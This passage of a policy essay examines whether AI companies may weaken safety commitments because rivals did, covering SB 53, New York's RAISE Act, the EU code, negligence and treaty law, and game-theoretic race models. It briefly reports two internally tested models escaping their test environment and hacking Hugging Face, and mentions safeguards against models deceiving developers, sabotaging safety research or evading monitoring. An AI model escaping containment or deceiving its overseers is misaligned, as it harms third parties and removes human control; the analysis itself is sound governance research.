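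In giving its justification, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule would cover a claim that matching a rival adds no risk. Companies know little about each other's safeguards, so a developer that guessed might struggle to show that its guess was reasonable. Saying only that competition is intense would be legally safer, but the public would learn much less.

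The Legislature also limited how companies can use comparisons with rivals' models. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A model's explanation of how to make a weapon can therefore fall outside the definition if a textbook gives a similar explanation, but not if only a rival's chatbot does.

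This is the closest California law comes to rejecting the futility argument, but it determines only which risks a framework must address. Each company still decides how much protection is enough.

### Breaking a policy still in force

A company must follow its framework until it changes it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a company for failing to do so, for up to $1 million per violation. The Legislature provided no defence based on competitors' conduct. But a company could write a competitor clause into its own framework, and it would still be complying with the framework if it used that clause exactly as written.

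The first public allegation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required safeguards at this rating against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies.

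The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI didn't mention competitors in its defence, although the model was part of its effort to regain the lead in AI coding. This makes sense because a company that says a rival broke its promise first admits to breaking its own, which it can avoid by reading its promise narrowly. OpenAI had also written the rule it was interpreting, and it published its interpretation in the model's safety report. If courts accept such clarifications, companies will seldom need to justify a formal change, let alone blame a rival.

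In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December.

Enforcement may remain rare. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The law protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, so those who reject their company's excuse can report to an official who can sue. But the maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

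### The policies companies wrote for the law

The Midas Project based its allegation on the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's competitor clause. Three months later, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under California law. That document has no competitor clause. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until it has added enough safeguards. Under this framework, OpenAI also measures how much a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons by comparing it with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

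If OpenAI used the competitor clause in its voluntary policy, it would therefore still have to satisfy the legal policy, but that one is vaguer. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards without saying how much risk is acceptable, and lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its risk assessments. A rival's conduct could therefore affect OpenAI's judgement under the legal policy even without a competitor clause. The vagueness would also make it harder to bring an allegation as specific as the Midas Project's.

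Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for California before the law took effect. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy, which may not have changed its legal obligations. Both companies now make their most explicit promises in documents they did not write to satisfy the law.

Promises in those documents may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, has long brought cases against companies that break their published privacy policies. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with renting out customers' details after promising not to. It also objected that Gateway had rewritten its policy to allow this and applied the new terms to people who had signed up under the old ones. A developer that changed a safety promise might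 similarly owe something to customers who had relied on it. Proving that reliance would be harder, because few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's policy on matters such as biological weapons.

### Duties that a company can't rewrite

Some of SB 53's requirements apply regardless of what a company writes in its framework. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. A large developer that released a model without its report, as some did in 2025, would now face a penalty and could not defend itself by pointing out that its rivals had done the same.

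The law is much weaker on incidents. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, count only if they materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the hack itself, and it had no breach of a reporting rule to excuse.

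A coalition of 15 states still demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The company had supported the law only after the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

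OpenAI was using competition here to argue for a common rule, and governments are more receptive to that argument than to competition as an excuse. Companies that make the argument also face an obvious reply. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't "complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Such rules could eventually set a minimum safety standard that no company can lower by changing its own policy.

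In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend California's decision to begin without one. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective policies, and that SB 53 will produce evidence for better ones. They also think California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

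### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers to implement, publish and adhere to safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, it will make a company's own policy legally binding. Because the Act is not yet in force, no developer has had the chance to defend a breach of it by pointing to a rival's conduct.

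The main difference is who can add to the rules. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department can also enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might use these powers to ask for better evidence from a company that says a competitor forced it to relax its safety commitments. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, one of the three that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reviews.

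### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code has separate commitments for safety measures, such as filters, and security measures, which protect a model from theft.

Williams and colleagues read the European security commitment as allowing a company to compare its model with open ones. The commitment exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is narrower than Google DeepMind's clause, which also covers models that are similar to public ones. The European exemption applies whether or not anyone has behaved badly.

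The safety commitment contains no matching exemption. A company that wanted weaker filters could still argue that the remaining risk is acceptable because a rival has already created most of it. European regulators would then have to decide whether "acceptable" refers to the risk a model adds or to the total risk people face.

### When someone sues for harm

Courts may have to consider the competition argument in an ordinary negligence case, where someone who was harmed claims that an AI company failed to take reasonable care. The company might reply that its safeguards were normal for the industry.

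American courts decided long ago that following common industry practice is not a complete defence. In 1928, two tugs without working radios to receive weather warnings lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting decision, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which the court found a breach of duty even though tugs commonly sailed without receivers. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Judge Learned Hand wrote of some precautions that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

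A court could still find each AI developer negligent even if all of them dropped the same filter. Industry practice does count as evidence, and Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight for this reason. A company will look especially careless if it drops a filter its rivals have kept, and less unusual if they have dropped theirs too.

A rival's conduct could also matter when a court weighs costs against benefits, as Hand did. Suppose a filter costs $20 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by one in a thousand. It prevents an expected $100 million of harm a year, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. But if nine out of ten attackers whom the filter stops would succeed with a rival's model instead, it prevents only $10 million of expected harm, less than it costs. This is the futility argument again, but in court the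 company would have to support it with evidence about attackers, which the other side's experts could challenge.

A company might also argue that it didn't cause the harm, because the attacker would have succeeded without its help. Courts often apply a "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. When several parties contribute, that test can let all of them escape liability. Williams and colleagues describe a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect the worker.

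The comparison fits best when an attacker used several models, each with weak safeguards. It fits less well when the attacker used only one model, because all five mines exposed the worker, while the chatbots the attacker never used contributed nothing to the attack. That model's maker would have to persuade a court that a competitor's unused product should relieve it of responsibility.

An earlier promise can weaken a company's legal position. Negligence usually requires that the harm was foreseeable, and Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognised a risk, built safeguards and later weakened them to match a competitor can hardly call the risk unforeseeable. Its old framework would be evidence against it. This could discourage companies from making promises, although a company that had never made one would still have trouble claiming ignorance of a danger its rivals had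 publicly described. A company that complied with its own framework could still be liable, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place.

Lawyers can even use competition as evidence of fault. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the company had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch the model a day before a Google event. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. A jury may see a company that rushed to beat a rival as one that knew it should have been more careful, rather than one that competition left with little choice.

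### Answering a breach with a breach

Contract law allows one side to stop performing after a serious breach by the other, but only if the two made their promises to each other. AI developers made most of their safety promises separately and to the public, so one company's breach does not release another under this rule.

Treaty law has a rule that would suit a real agreement among developers. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a breach is "material" if a state repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty among many states, any other party may suspend its own obligations if a material breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament is the standard example, because a state that secretly rearms endangers all those that have disarmed. A joint pause in AI development would be similar, since one company's secret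 training run could leave every other company behind. A filter against weapons advice is more like the humanitarian protections that Article 60 does not let states suspend in response to a breach, because it protects people outside the agreement.

International law is also strict about ending a treaty over a breach that hasn't happened yet. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia began building an alternative that would divert the river. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, five months before the diversion. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had acted too early, because building the alternative was not yet a breach. It also held that the treaty had survived even though both countries had violated it. Under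 this rule, a company would have a weak case if it said that a situation that had "not yet arisen", in Anthropic's phrase, released it from a promise.

Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy in the Second World War, is the best-known defendant to have been helped by an enemy's similar conduct. The Nuremberg tribunal found that he had broken the law of submarine warfare, partly because German submarines had sunk neutral merchant ships without warning. But the British Admiralty had ordered its forces to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The American admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed in writing that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. In light of this Allied conduct, the tribunal did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law. He received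 ten years for other crimes.

The Allies' conduct affected Dönitz's punishment but did not make his own conduct lawful. A rival's breach might likewise reduce an AI company's punishment without excusing its violation. Under SB 53, the size of a penalty depends on how severe the violation was, and the Attorney General can choose which cases to bring. A company that relaxed its safety practices after all its competitors did might hope for a smaller penalty or no case at all. But its position would be weaker than Dönitz's, because the navies of two countries that prosecuted him had done much the same thing, whereas California's Attorney General would have had no part in the competitors' lapses.

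## When does answering in kind keep a norm alive?

A developer that matches a rival's breach can claim to be defending the norm, because companies that expect retaliation have a reason to keep their promises. In game theory, two players can hold each other to a burdensome rule by retaliating if they can see each other's moves, care enough about the future, and sometimes forgive, but AI developers meet these conditions poorly.

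### A choice that two developers keep facing

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by breaking a rule whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither breaks it than if both do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested it in early 1950 by persuading two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

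Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each decide, with every new generation of models, whether to keep an expensive safeguard. The table shows their profits, with A's first.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A drops it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two developers choose only once, both drop the safeguard and earn 1 each, though they could have earned 3 each by keeping it. If they keep meeting, each can punish the other later for a breach now. How much that threat matters depends on *w*, the weight a developer puts on the future. A weight of 0.9 means a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents today.

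The harshest threat is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger. A developer using it keeps its safeguard until the other developer drops theirs, then permanently drops its own. Against such a rival, always keeping the safeguard earns 3 every round, for a total of 3/(1 − *w*). Dropping it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the safeguard is at least as profitable when *w* is 0.5 or more.

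Tit-for-tat is a milder threat, so it works only if developers are more patient. A developer can drop its safeguard for one round and get 5, restore it and get 0 while the rival retaliates, and then go back to getting 3. Over those two rounds it gets 5 instead of 3 + 3*w*, so it gains by lapsing unless *w* is at least two-thirds.

Ordinary impatience is a minor obstacle. A company that discounts future profits by 10 percent a year and releases a new generation every six months gives the next round a weight of about 0.95. Secrecy matters more. If a breach takes four rounds to discover, the cheater earns 5 four times before anyone responds, and even permanent retaliation deters it only if *w*⁴ is at least 0.5, which requires a weight of at least 0.84.

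### One misread move

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning computer tournaments in which no player ever misread a move. Suppose instead that developer A once wrongly concludes that B has dropped its safeguard.

| Round | A | B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | Keeps | A misreads B's move as a breach |
| 2 | Drops | Keeps | A retaliates |
| 3 | Keeps | Drops | A copies B's restraint, and B retaliates |
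| 4 | Drops | Keeps | A retaliates again |

The breaches then alternate until somebody makes another mistake. Each developer's average profit falls from 3 to 2.5, and in every round one of the two safeguards is missing. From round 3 on, each developer can truthfully say that the other broke the rule just before it did.

A second mistake may restore cooperation, but it's equally likely to leave both developers without safeguards. In the long run, each developer keeps its safeguard only half the time, however rare mistakes are, and average profit falls to 2.25. To see why, suppose B keeps its safeguard in a share *s* of all rounds, and A copies B's last move but gets it wrong in a share *e* of rounds. A then keeps its own safeguard in a share (1 − *e*)*s* + *e*(1 − *s*) of rounds. Since both developers follow the same strategy, their long-run shares must be equal, which happens only when *s*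 is one-half.

Lowering the error rate delays the first mistake but doesn't prevent it. If each of two developers errs in 1 percent of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, compared with about five if each errs in 10 percent. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even when errors are arbitrarily rare.

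People run into the same problem. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar studied accidents that make someone look less cooperative than they meant to be, such as a network failure that stops them from answering an email. These accidents reduced cooperation when the partner followed strict tit-for-tat, but a more generous partner could limit the damage.

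### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy was to overlook some breaches unconditionally. Too much generosity invites exploitation, so the question is how much a player can afford.

With the profits above, a developer that drops its safeguard once earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the rival retaliates in the next round, the developer earns 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. If the rival overlooks a share *q* of breaches, the expected loss is 3(1 − *q*). For a developer that cares about the next round almost as much as this one, a breach stops being profitable when that loss is at least 2, so the rival can overlook up to a third of breaches. A developer that planned to drop its safeguard for good would be deterred even if the rival overlooked half of them, so the rival needs to stay within the one-third limit to deter both.

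This modest generosity makes a large difference. If both developers overlook a third of breaches, they keep their safeguards about 97 percent of the time when 1 percent of moves go wrong, and about 79 percent when 10 percent do. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two generous players of this kind always return to cooperation, whereas players using grim trigger or tit-for-tat may not.

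Forgiveness also benefits the victim. If a tit-for-tat player breaches by mistake, a rival that retaliates starts the alternating pattern and earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while one that forgives earns 3 every round. Forgiving is better for the rival whenever *w* is above two-thirds, which is exactly when tit-for-tat deters breaches. A patient developer therefore has little reason to carry out the threat that tit-for-tat relies on.

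The share of defections a player can forgive depends on how much weight the players give the future. At a weight of 0.8, the share falls from a third to a sixth, and at two-thirds it falls to zero. Generosity can also fail if errors are frequent. AI developers usually release models in turn instead of simultaneously. For players who take turns, *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that stable cooperative strategies exist only if the error rate is below ½(1 − *c*/*b*), where *c* is the cost of cooperating and *b* is the benefit to the other player. If the benefit is three times the cost, players can tolerate errors in less than a third of moves. If it is only 10 percent larger than the cost, they can tolerate errors in less than 5 percent.

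### Why AI developers fit the game badly

Both developers in the game know what counts as a breach, and their only problem is the occasional slip. Real companies disagree about whether a safeguard is required, as OpenAI and its critics did over GPT-5.3-Codex. Error rates of 10 percent or more seem quite plausible for judgements about a rival's internal security.

Mistakes become more likely as the number of developers grows. If six developers each watch the other five, they make 30 judgements per round. With a 1 percent error rate, there is a 26 percent chance each round that at least one developer sees a breach that never happened. Retaliation also becomes harder to target. When a developer drops its safeguard to punish one rival, it also takes customers from the four that kept their word.

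The game might also end. A company may believe that the next generation of models will decide the race, in which case nobody will be left to retaliate. If each round has a one-in-three chance of being the last, a weight of 0.95 falls to about 0.63, too low for tit-for-tat to work. A catastrophe could also end the game. If a breach could cause one, companies have another reason to avoid breaches, but retaliation becomes just as dangerous. Suppose every dropped safeguard carries a 1 percent chance of disaster. If one misread move set off 20 rounds of alternating breaches, the chance of disaster would be about 18 percent, even though neither company had intended to break the rule.

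The table of profits also leaves out the public. Retaliation works in the game because it costs the offender money, and the players lose nothing by harming outsiders. But any other penalty of at least 2 would deter the offender equally well, and the public would keep the protection of the filters that a retaliating competitor would remove.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

All this assumes that a developer would want to drop its safeguard even if it were certain that its rival would keep its own. That may be false if a breach is dangerous enough to the developer itself.

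Suppose that breaching alone earns 2 instead of 5, and the other profits stay the same. A developer now does best by keeping its safeguard if the other keeps it, and by dropping it if the other drops it. This is an assurance game. Both keeping the safeguard and both dropping it are equilibria, because neither developer can do better by changing course alone, but both developers prefer the equilibrium in which they keep it. A developer that thinks its rival will keep the safeguard with probability *p* expects 3*p* from keeping its own and 1 + *p* from dropping it, so it should keep the safeguard if *p* is at least one-half.

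The risk of disaster could turn the first game into the second. If dropping the safeguard alone earns 5 but carries a chance *d* of a disaster that leaves nothing, the expected profit is 5(1 − *d*), which falls below 3 once *d* exceeds 40 percent. In a longer game a smaller risk would be enough, because a disaster would also wipe out future profits.

What a developer can achieve by matching a rival's breach depends on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of a matching breach keeps a tempted rival from breaking the rule. In an assurance game, a rival that breaks the rule alone makes itself worse off, so it probably acted by mistake or out of fear that others would break the rule too. Matching its breach would confirm that fear. Evidence that others will keep their safeguards would help more than a threat.

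Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that the answer depends on the level of risk. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their technology, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping a safe pace are both equilibria. At high risk, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

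The intermediate range of disaster rates per unit of time runs from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own technology improves, *β* is the rate at which it shrinks as the rival's improves, and *g* is the speed of safety research, on a scale where the fastest possible development has a speed of 1. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the range runs from 0.5 to 1. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

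In one example inside this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would prefer to slow down together. Threatening to race forever after any departure can hold them to a safe pace in this range, but carrying out the threat exposes everyone to the disaster. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about harm to the public, a safe pace would be easier to sustain.

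Company leaders talk as though they were in an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange along with Amodei's reply, "I would prefer that," and his warning that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Expectations might shift that quickly if each company had been waiting for the others.

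Those statements are weaker evidence than they look, because in a prisoner's dilemma, too, everyone prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing and has good reason to recommend it to rivals. The two games differ in whether a company would hold back once it was sure its rivals would, and no lab has been in that position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Developers may also disagree about the danger. A company that thinks the risk is small may see a prisoner's dilemma where its rivals see an assurance game, and if it broke its commitments, they would have reason to abandon restraint too.

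The game may also differ between safeguards. A company that lost control of its own model would suffer directly, which supports treating promises to pause as an assurance game. A filter against weapons advice mostly protects other people, so a company is probably more tempted to drop it while its rivals keep theirs.

### A floor that falls with the weakest rival

OpenAI's competitor clause suggests a different rule from tit-for-tat, since the company may lower its safeguards but must remain more protective than the careless rival. Suppose six developers all score 100 on some scale of protection, and each follows the rule "stay at least 5 points above the weakest rival". One then breaks the rule and falls to 60. If the other five lower their safeguards as far as the rule allows, all five end up at 65.

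The first breach lowers the average score from 100 to about 93, and the response lowers it to about 64. The five companies that followed the rule therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the decline, though each can truthfully say that it is safer than the offender.

The decline may not stop there. The first developer's breach gave it a 40-point cost advantage, which the others' response cuts to 5. To recover the full advantage, it would have to fall to 25, after which the others could fall to 30.

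The rule also doesn't lead developers to restore their safeguards. If the first developer returns to 100, the other five can stay at 65 unless a separate rule obliges them to go back up. If they do stay, the first developer may cite them and drop to 70.

A mistake can start the same process. Suppose the first developer had fallen only to 80, but the others thought it had fallen to 60. They would drop to 65, below the developer whose weakness they were citing, and that developer could then lower its own safeguards to 70.

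A different reference point would prevent most of this. If each developer compared itself with its median rival instead of its weakest, one breach would leave the other five at 100. If they kept the original rule but added a fixed minimum of 90, those five would fall only to 90, and the average would be 85.

The model shows how far the rule could let safeguards fall, but it doesn't predict how far companies would lower them. OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk might stop the fall well above 65 if strictly applied.

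### A race with no second round

Retaliation matters only if there is a later round to retaliate in. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build a transformative AI, which leaves no chance to punish anyone.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is larger, capability matters more and lowering safety helps less. Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, between 0 and 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

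Suppose two teams at full enmity know their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. The stronger team cuts its safety to 0.3. Its score, capability minus safety, is then 1.2, the most the weaker team could reach with no precautions. The stronger team wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the gap in capability had been larger, the stronger team could have kept more safety and still won.

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't adjust to a close race. Cutting safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times its safety level. With *n* teams, the cut also adds a risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

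With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this race, more enmity and more teams both increase the danger. It is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, sharing everyone's capabilities can be safer than letting each team know only its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry devotes more of a fixed pool of resources to speed.

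The result about information concerns how capable rivals are, so it isn't a reason to hide how well rivals protect their models. It also assumes a single round, in which a team can use what it learns about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut.

When firms can react to each other over time, the danger is secrecy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm whose new models stay hidden until release can race and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At intermediate risk, pacing can then survive only if the delay before the rival responds is short enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which would lengthen that delay just when companies most needed to see what their rivals were doing.

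Even then, faster news doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* considers two firms that can each stop for good, but each suspects the other might never stop. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, since a willing rival will soon follow. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until the other has stopped. In one very dangerous example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. Both can still agree to stop at once if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. With somewhat faster news, each prefers to wait for proof, and both race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when the average delay falls below about 0.56.

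Information may also provoke the company that is losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. Falling behind drove them to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, the first to break a safety norm is likely to be one that is behind. Retaliation would deter that company least, because a company that expects to lose puts little weight on later rounds.

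## What would make safety norms survive a breach?

Matching a rival's breach is a poor way to protect a safety norm, but the norm can still survive if breaking it no longer gives a company an advantage, if outsiders can quickly establish who broke it, or if nobody accepts one company's breach as a reason for another's. Most remedies help with only one or two of these conditions.

### How villages deal with cheats

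In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities avoid overusing shared pastures, forests and irrigation water, comparing arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. Farmers who share water face a temptation like that of AI developers, since each gains by taking extra but all lose if everyone does. In the lasting cases, people generally kept the rules as long as they believed that most others did, and occasional cheating didn't change that belief.

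Monitoring helped to sustain it. The monitors used the resource themselves or answered to those who did, and the work often took little effort. Where farmers took turns to draw water, the one waiting had a strong reason to check that the one before stopped on time. Monitoring also reassured people, because farmers who could see that their neighbours were complying had no need to cheat in self-defence.

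The punishments started small and rose with the seriousness and number of offences. A small fine shows the offender that somebody noticed and makes it easy to return to following the rules, whereas a heavy fine on someone in difficulty may only cause resentment. Ostrom retells a Japanese case in which leading villagers entered a closed common to cut poles for their vegetables because they feared losing the crop if they waited for opening day. The village accepted their reason and reduced the penalty to a donation to the local school, but the rule stayed in force for everyone else.

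AI developers are harder to police than farmers, who can see what their neighbours are doing, because outsiders can't see whether a company has protected its model weights. Much of the harm from a breach also falls on people outside the group. A light first penalty makes no sense for a breach that could kill thousands of people, but the first penalty could be set to match the danger. A late safety report might bring a public notice and a deadline, while the release of an unprotected model might immediately bring a large fine and an order to withdraw it.

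### A judge and a cap

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets countries retaliate against a breach of its rules, but they can't decide for themselves when or how much. A country that suspects a breach must first bring a complaint, which a panel of independent experts decides. If the losing country doesn't comply in a reasonable time and the two can't agree on compensation, the complainant may ask the WTO's members for permission to retaliate. They grant it unless every member objects, so the offender has no veto. If the offender disputes the amount, arbitrators limit it to the harm the breach does to the complainant's trade. The retaliation must end once the offender complies.

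The arbitrators' decisions show why the cap is useful. In 1999 the United States asked to retaliate against $520 million of European trade a year over the European Union's rules on imported bananas, and the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. In a dispute over hormone-treated beef the same year, the United States asked for $202 million and got $116.8 million. An injured party tends to overestimate what it may do in return, and an AI company judging a rival's lapse would have the same incentive to overestimate.

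The WTO's procedure would suit AI developers better than its penalty would. Requiring a neutral finding, a chance to comply, and an end date would make it harder for companies to abuse a right to match a rival's breach. But if companies responded by removing safeguards, a cap equal to the harm done would be dangerous, because each company could add as much risk as the rival had.

Independent confirmation would also reduce false alarms. If six developers watched one another with a 1 percent error rate, the chance of a false alarm in each round would be 26 percent. Requiring a separate body to confirm each accusation would lower that to about 0.3 percent, assuming the body had the same error rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the developers'. The real improvement would be smaller, since both could misread an ambiguous rule.

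Officially confirming a breach also gives rivals a better excuse to relax their own safety commitments, because they can point to a finding rather than just an accusation. Unless the finding also leads to a penalty for the company that broke its commitment, it may encourage rivals to follow, which it was supposed to prevent.

A neutral body also needs protection from the parties it judges. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost the members it needed to hear cases, because the United States had blocked new appointments. After that, a country that lost a case could stall it by appealing. An AI body that depended on the continuing consent of the biggest developers, or of one government, would have the same weakness.

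### Penalties that leave safeguards in place

When North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Japan and South Korea did not respond by building nuclear weapons. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. The sanctions did not make North Korea disarm, but the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons survived among its neighbours. American military protection probably had a lot to do with that, since it made restraint much less dangerous for them. An AI company that keeps its promises may similarly need some assurance that doing so won't ruin it.

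Fines are the simplest alternative to retaliation in kind. A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if the fine times the chance of paying it is at least as large as the gain from the breach. If skipping a safeguard saves $500 million and outsiders detect half of all breaches, the fine must be at least $1 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low.

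Developers could deposit money in advance with a trustee, who would release part of a developer's deposit whenever an independent body confirmed that it had broken its safety commitments. The forfeited money could pay for outside testing or compensate victims. It should not go to competitors, because they would then profit from making accusations. A deposit would reduce the temptation to break commitments even for a company that expects to lose the race, because the trustee already holds its money. But companies would have to agree to pay the deposit, and the most careless would be the least likely to agree.

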